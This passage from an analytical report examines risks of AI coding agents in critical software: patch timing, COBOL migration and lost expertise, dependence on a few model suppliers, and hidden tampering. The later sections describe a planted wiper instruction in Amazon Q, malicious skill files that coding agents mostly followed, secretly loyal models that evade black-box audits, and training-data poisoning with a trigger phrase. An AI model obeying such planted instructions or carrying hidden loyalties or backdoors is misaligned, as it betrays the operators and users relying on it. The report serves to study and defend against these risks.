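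Richman and Worcester (2026), in *NSA’s internal communications system goes down*, quote Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin describing a more dramatic theory he heard from an industry expert he didn't name. The expert believed that AI programs able to fix their own code had set off a chain of changes that older systems couldn't handle. If so, agents would have been editing live software, as Kiro did at Amazon. But this is one person's guess, and nothing in the accounts from Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan or the NSA supports it.

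### Patch quickly or test for longer?

People who favor speed point out that attackers have similar tools and don't need anyone's approval to use them. The PHP attacks began within hours of the official fix. An operator can usually recover from a bad patch but can't make stolen medical records secret again. Once attackers have read a patch, each extra day the operator spends testing it leaves its systems with a flaw the attackers know about.

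But hurried changes are dangerous in themselves. Yuval Itzchakov, a co-founder of a company that tests other firms' defenses, told Reuters that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing, and tend to change components that everything else depends on. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that companies often have to test updates individually to see whether they interfere with other software. The person who approves a patch may know little about how it will affect other systems. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the approver "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches".

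About three weeks after the PHP alarm, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro. Some experts concluded that people had overstated the threat, partly because the attack was hard to carry out against live systems. But there might have been few break-ins because so many operators patched or went offline, and nobody can know what would have happened if they had waited.

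How quickly to patch also depends on the system. The table below uses invented figures for two systems to compare the average loss from patching at once with the loss from testing for a week first. For both systems, an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage, and a week of testing cuts this to 0.5%. For the hospital's public portal, an outage costs $100,000, a break-in costs $5 million, and waiting a week brings a 1% chance of a break-in. The netting program runs on a private network, so the chance of a break-in that week is only 0.01%, but an outage costs $50 million and a break-in $100 million.

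| | Patch today | Test for a week |
|---|---|---|
| Public patient portal | $2,000 | $50,500 |
| Private netting program | $1,000,000 | $260,000 |

The hospital should patch its portal today, and the clearing house should test first. A rule that made both patch within a day, or both test for a week, would be wrong for one of them. The answer for the clearing house could change quickly if attackers got into the private network, since a 1% chance of a break-in would raise its cost of waiting to $1.25 million.

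NSANet is more like the netting program. It isn't connected to the internet, so an outsider would have struggled to reach its PHP flaws. On the public evidence, the agency may have had more time for testing than the website operators it told to hurry. It might still have had good reasons to act, such as the risk from a disloyal employee. Also, a month passed between the public fix and the outage.

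A third approach is to rush fewer patches. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra suggested starting with the 26 Microsoft flaws that the US government had added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities by October. If an operator could somehow identify the 1.4% of flaws that attackers would use, it would need to rush only about 19 patches out of 1,400. At the assumed 0.1% risk per patch, the chance that any of them would break something would be about 2%. The operator could then test the rest at its own pace and regain much of its control over the timetable.

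But such a list mostly records attacks that have already happened. Attackers may soon start exploiting a flaw that nobody is exploiting now, especially if a model can turn its patch into a working attack overnight. Microsoft is now testing "risk cohorts", which group flaws by the kind of environment they affect. That should help operators set aside patches they don't need urgently. It also gives Microsoft more say over what its customers fix first, and those without the staff to check the grouping will probably follow it.

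Longer testing wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Microsoft's July fix ran in production for more than three months before it failed, far longer than any operator would spend testing a security patch. Another month of testing on the same weak machines would have found nothing, but a single test on newer machines with heavy, realistic traffic would have had a much better chance of exposing the fault.

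Some specialists are hopeful. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that he thinks discoveries of flaws will peak and then fall as companies repair the underlying problems in their software. He compares the present disruption to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is annoying but better than letting it collapse. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, says in The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) that AI helps defenders more than attackers, although patching at such a scale can cause problems.

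A given version of a program contains a limited number of flaws, and each repair leaves fewer for attackers to find. If MDASH is working through decades of old Windows code, it should eventually run short of easy flaws to find. But companies keep adding new code, and coding agents let them add it faster. Epic's latest release contained 30% more code than the one a year earlier. Newer models may also find flaws that today's models miss, which would start another surge of repairs in code that people thought they had finished fixing.

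Microsoft's November total was lower than October's, but this is weak evidence that the peak has passed. The two figures come from different sources, and the monthly count also fell in August before more than doubling in September.

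## Lost knowledge and reliance on a few AI suppliers

An operator deciding whether to rush a patch needs someone who knows what the patched program does. Employees usually gain that knowledge by writing the program or repairing it for years. If agents do that work instead, fewer employees will learn the program, and after enough retirements the operator may be unable to judge an agent's changes or make its own. It would then have to keep buying the work from an AI supplier, and many other operators might depend on the same one.

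Lost knowledge and reliance on a few AI suppliers can both exist without causing an outage, so they are harder to document than a deleted database. The evidence comes from short experiments on learning, tests on old code, and a few cases in 2026 in which customers lost access to a model or couldn't get one.

### What programmers learn when AI writes the code

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a controlled experiment, done at Anthropic, with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The researchers randomly gave half of the programmers a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. All the programmers had up to 35 minutes to finish two tasks with Trio and were told to work as fast as possible. They then took a 14-question quiz without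 AI.

The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the other group about 65%. The paper reports a 17% gap, and Anthropic's own summary gives the second group's average as 67%, but the reported difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15 percentage points. If the assistant made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The AI group took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 25 for the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

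The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test whether someone can see that code is wrong and explain why. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and had to work out the fixes themselves. That practice probably helped them on the quiz, and a reviewer needs the same practice to reject an agent's faulty change.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who let it write all the code finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Two others had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Seven who asked only about concepts scored 65%, about the same as people without AI. These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own methods, so the high scorers may have been more curious to begin with.

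The writer Tom Smykowski objects that the study measures how people learn a new library, not their programming ability in general (InfoQ, 2026). He is right, and nobody in the experiment lost a skill they already had. But the result still matters to operators, because a new employee at a clearing house spends much of the first year learning an unfamiliar system. A bigger weakness is that the experiment lasted about an hour and the participants had no job that depended on knowing Trio. Shen and Tamkin also expect, plausibly but without having tested it, that coding agents will harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require less from the user.

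Two other studies had similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, but this wasn't true of those linked to the teams for two elite competitions. The researchers think that having to qualify for contests without AI selects people who use AI to practice more effectively rather than to avoid practice.

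None of this shows that banks or hospitals have already lost expertise. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) acknowledges that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale. Suppliers' records show what people do with AI, but not what they could do without it. An operator's own records may likewise show that an employee approved 200 changes this year, but not whether she could have written any of them herself.

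### What old COBOL code contains

Many banks already run programs that few of their employees understand. A lot of code written in COBOL, a business programming language from the late 1950s, still runs on mainframes in banks, insurers and government agencies. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) cites an estimate that COBOL handles 95% of cash-machine transactions in the United States. The developers who built these systems have mostly retired, few universities teach the language, and decades of edits have left the documentation out of date. The code may therefore be the only complete record of a bank's rules.

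Some of those rules are easy to miss. Suppose a savings program calculates one day's interest on $1,900 at 3% a year, which is $1,900 × 0.03 ÷ 365, or 15.62 cents. COBOL drops the extra digits unless the programmer has written ROUNDED, so the customer receives 15 cents. A new version in Java that rounds to the nearest cent pays 16. Rounding would add about half a cent per account per day on average, or roughly $1.8 million a year for a bank with a million accounts.

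The bank may have chosen to drop the digits, or a programmer may have forgotten a word in 1983. Either way, customer contracts and tax reports may now depend on the 15 cents. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026) uses the term "broken-as-usual" for behavior that never matched a product's original definition but has become part of the product. An agent that corrects such behavior changes what customers receive, and one that copies it may preserve a mistake. Someone at the bank should decide whether to correct or copy it, but they can do that only if they know there is a choice to make.

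### How well agents read COBOL

Anthropic claims that Claude Code can map how old programs depend on one another, document forgotten processes and translate the code one component at a time. It says this lets teams finish the work in quarters instead of years. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s COBOL Bet Shakes Mainframe Economics* reports that shares in mainframe maker IBM fell about 13.2% on the day Anthropic published the claim. IBM replied that moving code can't replicate "decades of hardware-software integration", according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline 'cost-prohibitive' COBOL modernization*.

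Both companies have something to sell, and IBM doesn't reject AI translation as such. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) describes IBM's own tool, which proposes a structure for the Java program and then translates the COBOL one paragraph (a named block of instructions) at a time. The developer can see each original paragraph when requesting its translation.

AI models' training data contains relatively little COBOL, because banks keep their COBOL code confidential. According to *CoSTAR* (2026), COBOL makes up 0.0186% of the programming-language text in The Stack v3, a public collection of code.

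The most detailed public test comes from a competitor. Rosenbaum, in *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?*, had Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, extract the business rules from two real programs that the US government had used to calculate Medicare payments. He is the technology chief of Swimm, which sells a different way of analyzing old code. His team ran the agent three times on each program:

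| | Hospice payments | Outpatient payments |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 4,692 | 18,835 |
| Share of paragraphs the agent mentioned | 69–86% | 24–35% |

In all three runs on the larger program, the agent extracted no rules from the main paragraph that calculates payments. It also gave wrong dollar amounts for some legal limits, such as $1,300 where the code had $1,288.

Rosenbaum's team then checked 280 rules from the best run on the smaller program and found that 11 were missing a condition. For example, the program uses one payment formula only when a claim has more than zero but fewer than 32 units of care, and the agent left out "more than zero". If the area's wage index were 1, a new program built on that description would calculate a rate of 98.19 + 44.72 = $142.91 for a claim with no care.

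These are serious errors, but the test probably understates how well agents now perform. Rosenbaum published no comparable results for Swimm's tool or for human analysts, and his team removed the helpful comments from the code. Opus 4.6 is also an old model, and Opus 5 did much better in the code-review tests by Yang and colleagues.

The test also stopped at a written description. Under Anthropic's recommended method, the bank runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and compares the results. This would expose a wrong dollar limit as soon as a test case reached it, but it would expose the missing condition only if someone included a claim with zero units. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* notes that banks and other large companies often have test data for only a limited number of real situations. It describes using agents to generate more tests,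 so that more of the unusual paths through both programs run. That should help a lot with accidental differences, but it can't settle whether the customer should get 15 cents or 16.

### Recovering knowledge or losing the people who have it

Suppose a bank has two COBOL programmers close to retirement. An agent drafts an explanation of every program, and the two programmers correct the drafts and tell younger colleagues what the code can't show, such as why one group of customers never pays a fee. The bank may then understand its software better than it has for decades.

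The second bank has the agent translate the code directly into Java. The tests pass, and the bank lets both programmers go early to save money. *CoSTAR* describes direct translation as a shortcut that skips understanding the program. If the agent dropped a condition that no test covers, the people most likely to notice have left.

More people will be able to read the second bank's new code, including any mistakes in it, because Java programmers are much easier to find than COBOL programmers. However, someone who reads a line that drops fractions of a cent still may not know whether the bank intended that.

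Anthropic's own method relies on the bank's COBOL engineers to supply knowledge of regulations and business priorities, and to decide whether the tests are good enough. The project needs these engineers most, but its success would also make them the easiest employees to dismiss. In *COBOL-Coder* (2026), three practitioners who tried several models on COBOL compared them to junior developers producing first drafts. The sample is small and the models are now old, but the comparison fits the two banks well, because a first draft is useful to a bank that still has someone senior enough to correct it.

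AI can therefore restore lost understanding, but a bank has to do this while its last experts are still there to check the results. The Medicare agency finished converting its payment programs to Java in January 2022, before today's coding agents existed, so operators can leave COBOL without using agents. Agents make migration cheaper, so many banks that had put it off will probably go ahead. Some of them will skip understanding the code, which is the expensive part.

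### Ten institutions and one model

An operator that can't do the work itself has to rely on a supplier's model. If many operators rely on the same model, they may also make the same mistakes at the same time.

Suppose ten institutions each face a 1% chance per year that an AI model introduces a serious defect into their software. If the risks are independent, there is a 90.4% chance (0.99^10) that none is hit in a given year and a 9.1% chance (10 × 0.01 × 0.99^9) that exactly one is, which leaves about 0.4% for two or more. If all ten share a model and one fault hits them together, the chance of two or more being hit is 1%, as is the chance of all ten being hit. The table adds two intermediate cases. In the first, a tenth of each institution's risk comes from a shared fault. In the second, five institutions use one model and five use another, and the two models fail independently.

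| | At least one hit | Two or more hit | All ten hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 9.6% | 0.4% | Practically never |
| A tenth of the risk shared | 8.7% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Two models, five institutions each | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| One model for all ten | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Each institution has about a 1% risk in every row, so its risk manager would see no reason to prefer one arrangement to another. Sharing a model also makes years with any failure about a tenth as common. But if one hospital's record system fails, ambulances can take patients to the other nine, which they can't do if all ten fail at once. A society that depends on these institutions should usually prefer frequent small failures to a rare failure of all of them.

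Splitting the institutions between two suppliers' models reduces the chance of all of them failing at once from one year in 100 to one in 10,000. It also doubles the chance that at least five fail at once. These figures assume that the two models fail independently, but they may not, since they are trained on much of the same public code.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, develop this point mathematically. They work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, but the August paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They measure risk by expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases. In the worst 1% of years in the example above, an average of 1.4 of the ten institutions (14%) are hit if their risks are independent. With 100 independent institutions, the share falls to about 4.4%. With one shared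 model, it stays at 100% however many institutions there are, which is why Nagaraj and Lee call the shared model a risk that institutions can't diversify away.

The paper concludes that monitoring can't remove this risk and that only prevention will, including less dependence on any single model. That conclusion is strongest for agents that act directly and weaker for those that only open pull requests, because it assumes that review can't stop an irreversible action. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and it leaves fitting its own model to real data for later work. It therefore gives a good reason to worry about shared AI models, but no estimate of how likely a shared failure is.

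The risk is probably much lower than the bottom row of the table shows. Ten banks that use the same model still have different code, tests and reviewers, and they release changes on different days. If the model misreads "reject payments after 16:00" for all of them, some will catch the mistake, and the first bank affected can warn the others. A fault that stays hidden at every bank until the same busy day at the end of a quarter would be more dangerous, because none of them would get that warning.

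It's hard to tell how concentrated the market is. PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 are its customers. Epic also uses Claude Code. But a customer may use a model for emails and not for payment code, and large banks often buy from several suppliers. Fortune (2026) lists coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as rivals to Cursor. That list makes the market look more varied than it is, because one company's agent can run another company's model. For example, the Cursor agent that deleted PocketOS's database was running Claude.

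### When customers lose a model

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws in it.

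Programs that Fable had already written kept running, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so an operator in the middle of a project could have switched to one of them the same evening. In a message quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced on June 30 that the Department of Commerce had lifted the controls. Customers began to regain access to Fable the next day, 19 days after they had lost it.

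*Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* (Crosman, 2026) reports that when a request triggers the restored model's security controls, an older model, Opus 4.8, now answers instead. A bank asking about a weakness in its own code might therefore get its answer from a different model than it expected. Anthropic had reasons for adding safeguards, and the government had pushed for them, but customers had no say. To use Fable, they had already had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. A model update can also change the code a model writes in ways that no announcement mentions. If a new version starts to read "after 16:00" as the time a payment arrives instead of the time it is processed, the next payment rule it writes for each customer may be different.

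Commercial disputes can also cut off access to a model. In June, SpaceX agreed to buy the company behind Cursor for $60 billion in stock, and Shah and Kalia report that it completed the purchase in August. On August 28, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, with a proposed shutoff date of November 12. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI used a clause that let it cancel after a change of owner, and refused to give Cursor any future models in the meantime.

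The contract allowed at most 76 days' notice. A startup could switch models in an afternoon, but a hospital software vendor that has to test each new model before using it might need longer than 76 days. The vendor would have done nothing to cause the problem, which began with a sale between two other companies. However, IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that developers could still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own accounts. IDC also thinks the withdrawal helps OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, and will push suppliers to tie their models and agents more closely together. That would make later switches harder.

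A supplier's power over prices depends on how easily its customers can leave. Suppose a software vendor pays $1 million a year for an agent. Moving to a rival at the same price would cost $300,000 in testing and training, while rebuilding a team of programmers would take two years and cost $6 million a year. The supplier can charge up to about $300,000 more in the first year before the vendor has a financial reason to move. If all the rivals raise their prices together, the vendor's only alternative is to rebuild the team, and it would have to pay the higher prices in the meantime. Losing the ability to program without agents therefore weakens a customer's bargaining position, even if the customer would never have used that ability.

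In these cases the supplier acted openly. A supplier that secretly altered its customers' code would be a different and more serious danger.

### European banks without Mythos

Some operators couldn't get the best model. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April, JPMorgan Chase was the only bank it named. Other large US banks soon had access. On April 21, Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* reported that European banks could expect access within days or weeks.

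By June, no institution in the eurozone was yet on the list, according to The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*. The head of Germany's central bank had called for all institutions to have access. StratNews Global quotes the bank's chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, urging European governments to approach Anthropic, "or rather the United States". In May, The Standard's *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI assisted cyberattacks* reported that Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), considered the lack of access a disadvantage.

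The ECB, which supervises the largest eurozone banks, didn't accept this as an excuse for doing nothing. Canepa's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* reports that on July 7 the ECB gave the banks four months to plan for attacks that use AI. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to the newer Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

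Eurozone banks gained indirectly from other organizations' access. When Microsoft repairs a flaw that a model has found in Windows, banks in Frankfurt get the fix as well as banks in New York. But Microsoft doesn't repair a German bank's own COBOL code, so the bank had to rely on weaker models or its own staff, while an American competitor could use Mythos. Anthropic had a good reason to restrict Mythos, since it could write attacks. But a private company and the US government had a large say in which banks could search their own software with the best tool, and European supervisors could do little beyond asking for access.

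### Gradual disempowerment and the case for competition

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this worry to whole societies, arguing that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. Institutions have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people as workers, customers and citizens. A bank that needs programmers, for example, has to keep enough of them willing to work there, so it has a reason to listen when they object to a bad rule. That reason weakens as AI replaces them. A bank that keeps its programmers has higher costs than rivals that switch to AI, so each bank has a reason to keep replacing them even if all the banks would prefer to stop together. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually become an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's ability to decide its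 own future.

The first steps of this argument are visible in software. At the customer-support company that He and colleagues studied, human review became less common as output grew, without anyone having to decide that it mattered less. But the argument needs many more steps to reach a permanent loss of control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this argument and a similar scenario for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is doubtful, since AI companies depend on reliable power, working courts and customers who can pay. People also react to failures. Amazon added reviews after its outages, and other operators can slow down after a bad enough failure.

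Another reply is that competition keeps any one supplier from gaining much control. If Anthropic raises prices or withdraws a model, a bank can buy from OpenAI or Google. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) argues that banks also have bargaining power, because AI companies need the banks' private data to improve models for finance. An operator can also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The supplier can't withdraw or change a copy that the operator already has. In November, Willison wrote about running one such model, Qwen 3.8 27B, on his laptop.

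This reply is persuasive about prices and withdrawal. Customers had other models during Fable's suspension, and Cursor's users could also choose other models. Open-weight models would not have fully replaced Mythos for the European banks if they were worse at finding flaws, but they limit how badly a supplier can treat its customers.

Competition between AI suppliers does much less to prevent shared faults and lost knowledge. If ten banks download the same open-weight model, they share its mistakes just as they would share Claude's, and no supplier can correct all the copies at once. A bank whose staff no longer understand its payment code can replace Claude with Codex in a week, but it will be no better at judging what Codex writes. Competition between banks also helps drive the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a bank that keeps paying people to understand its code has higher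 costs than one that doesn't.

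## Hidden changes by attackers, suppliers or the AI itself

A bank whose staff can't judge what a coding agent writes also can't tell whether someone has tampered with the agent. The deletion at PocketOS was accidental and obvious, but someone who alters software on purpose usually wants to hide the change. A trusted coding agent is useful for this because staff already expect it to edit the operator's code.

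AI coding agents tend to have a great deal of access. Gumbley and Ryan, in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, point out that developers need broad permissions to do their jobs, so malicious code that gets in through their computers can reach sensitive systems. An agent running with a developer's permissions can reach the same systems. It also takes instructions from files and outside tools as well as from its user, so whoever controls any of these can influence what it does.

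An outside attacker, someone at the AI supplier or the AI system itself could use this position. Attackers have already tried, but there is no public evidence that a supplier has. The best-documented cases of AI systems acting without authorization against outside software projects and companies come from tests of the systems' hacking skills.

### Thompson's corrupted compiler

The classic argument about corrupt tools comes from Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described how he had altered a compiler so that whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added a secret password that let him in as any user. Someone reading the login program's source code would find nothing wrong, but the trick was still visible in the compiler's source code, so he made the compiler recognize its own source code too.

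Programmers use the existing version of a compiler to build the next one. Once Thompson had built the corrupt version, he could delete his changes from the source code, and the corrupt compiler would put them back into every new version it built. The login program would stay open to him "with no trace in source anywhere".

Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you didn't totally create yourself, and that no amount of checking the source will protect you if the tools are corrupt. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly all software, since no hospital or clearing house can write its own compilers. Coffee (2004), in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, argued more practically for treating important systems as untrustworthy and putting independent limits on what they can do. A clearing house's members apply such a limit when they calculate their own bills from their own records,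 a check that works whichever compiler built the netting program.

Infected compilers have also appeared in practice. In the blog post *Ken Thompson*, jpluimers (2016) points to a virus that affected Delphi, a programming tool, in 2009.

### How far the argument carries over to AI models

A corrupt coding agent is easier to catch than Thompson's compiler in one respect, because an agent that opens a pull request has to put its change in the source code people read, where Thompson's change never appeared. But a reviewer who reads the change may not recognize it as deliberate. Anyone who found Thompson's secret password would know somebody had planted it, whereas a payment rule that uses the sender's own time stamp, and so lets a bank backdate a late message, looks like an ordinary shortcut. A reviewer who objected to the rule would probably assume it was a mistake.

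The agent is much harder to inspect than a compiler. A compiler has source code, and specialists can analyze even its compiled machine code. An AI model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can work out everything the model will do by reading them. Programmers can also check one compiler against another, because both should turn the same source code into programs that behave the same way. But two models that nobody has tampered with often write different code for the same request, so a difference between them is weak evidence of tampering.

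AI has only a loose parallel to the way Thompson's compiler passed on its flaw. Models help build their successors, so a corrupt one could in principle pass on a flaw through the training code or data it writes, but this is conjecture. People at the AI company still choose what to train on, and a new model learns from a great deal of material that the old one did not write or alter.

Testing the finished program protects an operator against a corrupt agent about as well as against a corrupt compiler. An independent recalculation of the netting would expose C's missing debt, regardless of who wrote the filter or why. Tests on ordinary trades are much less likely to catch a change that does nothing until one member sends one unusual message.

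### A planted instruction in Amazon's Q assistant

In July 2025, someone got a malicious instruction into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant that programmers can add to the widely used code editor Visual Studio Code. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that a person claiming responsibility submitted a pull request to the public codebase on July 13 and that Amazon shipped the instruction on July 17.

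The instruction directed the assistant to wipe users' files and disrupt their Amazon cloud services. According to Lazzaro's *AI coding tools exploded in 2025* (2025), the release passed Amazon's verification and was available for two days. In its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), AWS confirmed that the malicious code had reached users but said that a syntax error had stopped it from running. It changed nothing in customers' systems. AWS withdrew the release, replaced the credentials involved and published a clean version.

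Customers seem to have escaped harm because the attacker made an error, not because of any safeguard. The error may have been deliberate, since the person reportedly wanted to embarrass Amazon over its "security theater", not to carry out an attack. Programmers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, but probably far fewer received this version in two days.

The incident is good evidence that an outsider can get instructions into a trusted coding tool and have its maker distribute them. But it provides little evidence about hidden changes, because people notice quickly when their files vanish. To gain lasting influence over a payment program, an attacker would have needed the assistant to make a small edit that looked normal, which nobody tried here.

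Other attackers have done real damage. Lazzaro cites Zak Cole, a developer for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who said a fake extension for Cursor had emptied his digital wallet. The security company CrowdStrike saw several groups exploit a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, to steal credentials and install harmful software. Still, as of December 2025, no breach of an AI coding tool had led to a widespread attack.

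Companies also keep finding new weaknesses in these tools. AWS disclosed in *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) that the software behind Amazon Q's plugins could run commands from a malicious project if the user had agreed to trust the project. The disclosure is not evidence that anyone exploited the flaw.

### The Transurban study

An attacker can also corrupt the instructions an agent reads, without changing the agent itself. Programmers often give agents "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts for specific kinds of work, and many download them from public collections. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a skill is malicious. Some of the researchers work at Transurban, an Australian toll-road company whose engineers have begun to explore coding agents.

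The researchers tested two coding agents available at Transurban, Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code, without attacking the company itself. They had six AI models disguise each of 471 known attack commands as routine work, then gave the resulting 2,826 files to both agents. Each agent worked in an isolated test project where its only task was to build a simple web application.

| | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
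|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 2,816 | 2,813 |
| Agent showed that it meant to run the harmful command | 95.5–96.1% | 71.6–74.0% |
| The same, for commands that send data to an outsider | 95.5% | 38.5% |
| Runs in which the agent recognized an attack and refused | 17 | 95 |

These percentages measure what the agents said they would do. The researchers confirmed that a harmful command had executed in only one of the 5,629 runs. They attribute this mainly to the test conditions, since each run ended after two minutes and the isolated project restricted what an agent could do. That is plausible, but it means the study can't show how often an attack would have succeeded.

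The figure for Qwen Code is also less certain than it looks. Three AI judges read the transcripts, and they agreed with each other about Qwen no more often than chance would predict. One judge's verdicts alone would give a rate of 22%, and another's would give 95%. The researchers labeled a sample by hand and estimated the rate at about 71% (range 66% to 76%), which makes the majority verdict fairly believable.

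The most worrying result, in the last row of the table, is that the two agents together recognized an attack in 112 runs, about 2% of the total. When they didn't follow a harmful command, they had usually overlooked it or moved on to the web application. But the researchers had set both agents to carry out every action without asking anyone, and an engineer who had to approve each command might have stopped many of the harmful ones. The researchers also didn't test Claude Code or Codex, which may do better or worse.

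Malicious skills exist outside the laboratory. The paper cites a survey of 98,380 public skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. If engineers at a company installed 100 skills at random, the chance that at least one was malicious would be about 15% (1 − 0.9984^100). The true chance for a careful company is probably lower, because engineers don't choose at random and popular skills get more scrutiny. However, the survey can't have found every malicious skill.

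### What an attacker would still need

An attack like this would reach a clearing house only if an engineer brought in the malicious file, the agent acted on it without anyone stopping it, and that engineer's computer had access to the netting code or the credentials that protect it. The attacker would then have broken in, which is serious but not new. To change A's bill unnoticed, the attacker would still have to get an edit past the reviewers, DTCC's comparison with the old system and A's own records, which would be much harder than stealing data or demanding a ransom.

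Fewer people would object to a hidden change in the health-record and logistics systems. If an attacker altered a hospital's access log to omit one user, no patient would have a reason to complain. The gaps that Epic found in MyChart's audit trail had a similar effect, although nobody planted them.

A port has a similar weakness when the people who hold the records benefit from the change. Suppose a customs program wrongly lets one importer's containers skip inspection. The importer, the carrier and the buyer have copies of the paperwork, but they all benefit when the goods clear sooner, so none is likely to report the fault. Only the customs authority loses, and to catch the fault it would have to notice that one importer's inspections had stopped.

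### Suppliers, insiders and secret loyalties

An AI supplier wouldn't need to break in, because its customers have already given its model access to their code. A model has a secret loyalty if it covertly serves a particular person or group while appearing to work normally for everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) discusses this danger. Seizing power has usually required the help of many people, some of whom refuse or warn others. That protection disappears if AI systems secretly loyal to one leader can do those people's work.

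The argument is about governments and armies, but part of it applies to ordinary software. A dishonest executive at a software vendor who wanted a back door in a hospital system once needed the help of at least one programmer, who might have reported the plan. With a secretly loyal agent, the executive might not need to tell anyone at the vendor. But someone at the AI supplier would still have to train the loyalty into the model, and training a large model takes many people.

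Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small open models to have a secret loyalty in conversation. They found that tests from the outside mostly missed the loyalty, while checks of the training data could find it. This matters to operators because they can usually test a model only from the outside. A hospital can question a commercial model, but normally only the supplier can examine its training data.

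A supplier that altered code for all its customers would run a high risk of discovery. Suppose 50 operators receive the same hidden change and each has a 5% chance of noticing it in a given year. If those chances are independent, there is a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) that at least one notices and can warn the rest. A change aimed at a single operator would have only a 5% chance of discovery. Wide use of one model therefore gives some protection against crude tampering with every customer's code, but much less against tampering with a single customer's code.

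A supplier that made hidden changes would also risk its whole business, since few banks would buy from it again if they found out. That risk is a strong deterrent for the company, but a weaker one for an employee acting alone or a government that can pressure the company. There is no public evidence that either has done this with a commercial coding agent.

### 250 poisoned documents

An outsider might also try to corrupt a model by planting documents in its training data, much of which comes from the public web. Researchers used to assume that this would become impractical as models grew, because the attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data. A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues,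 2025).

Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make it produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

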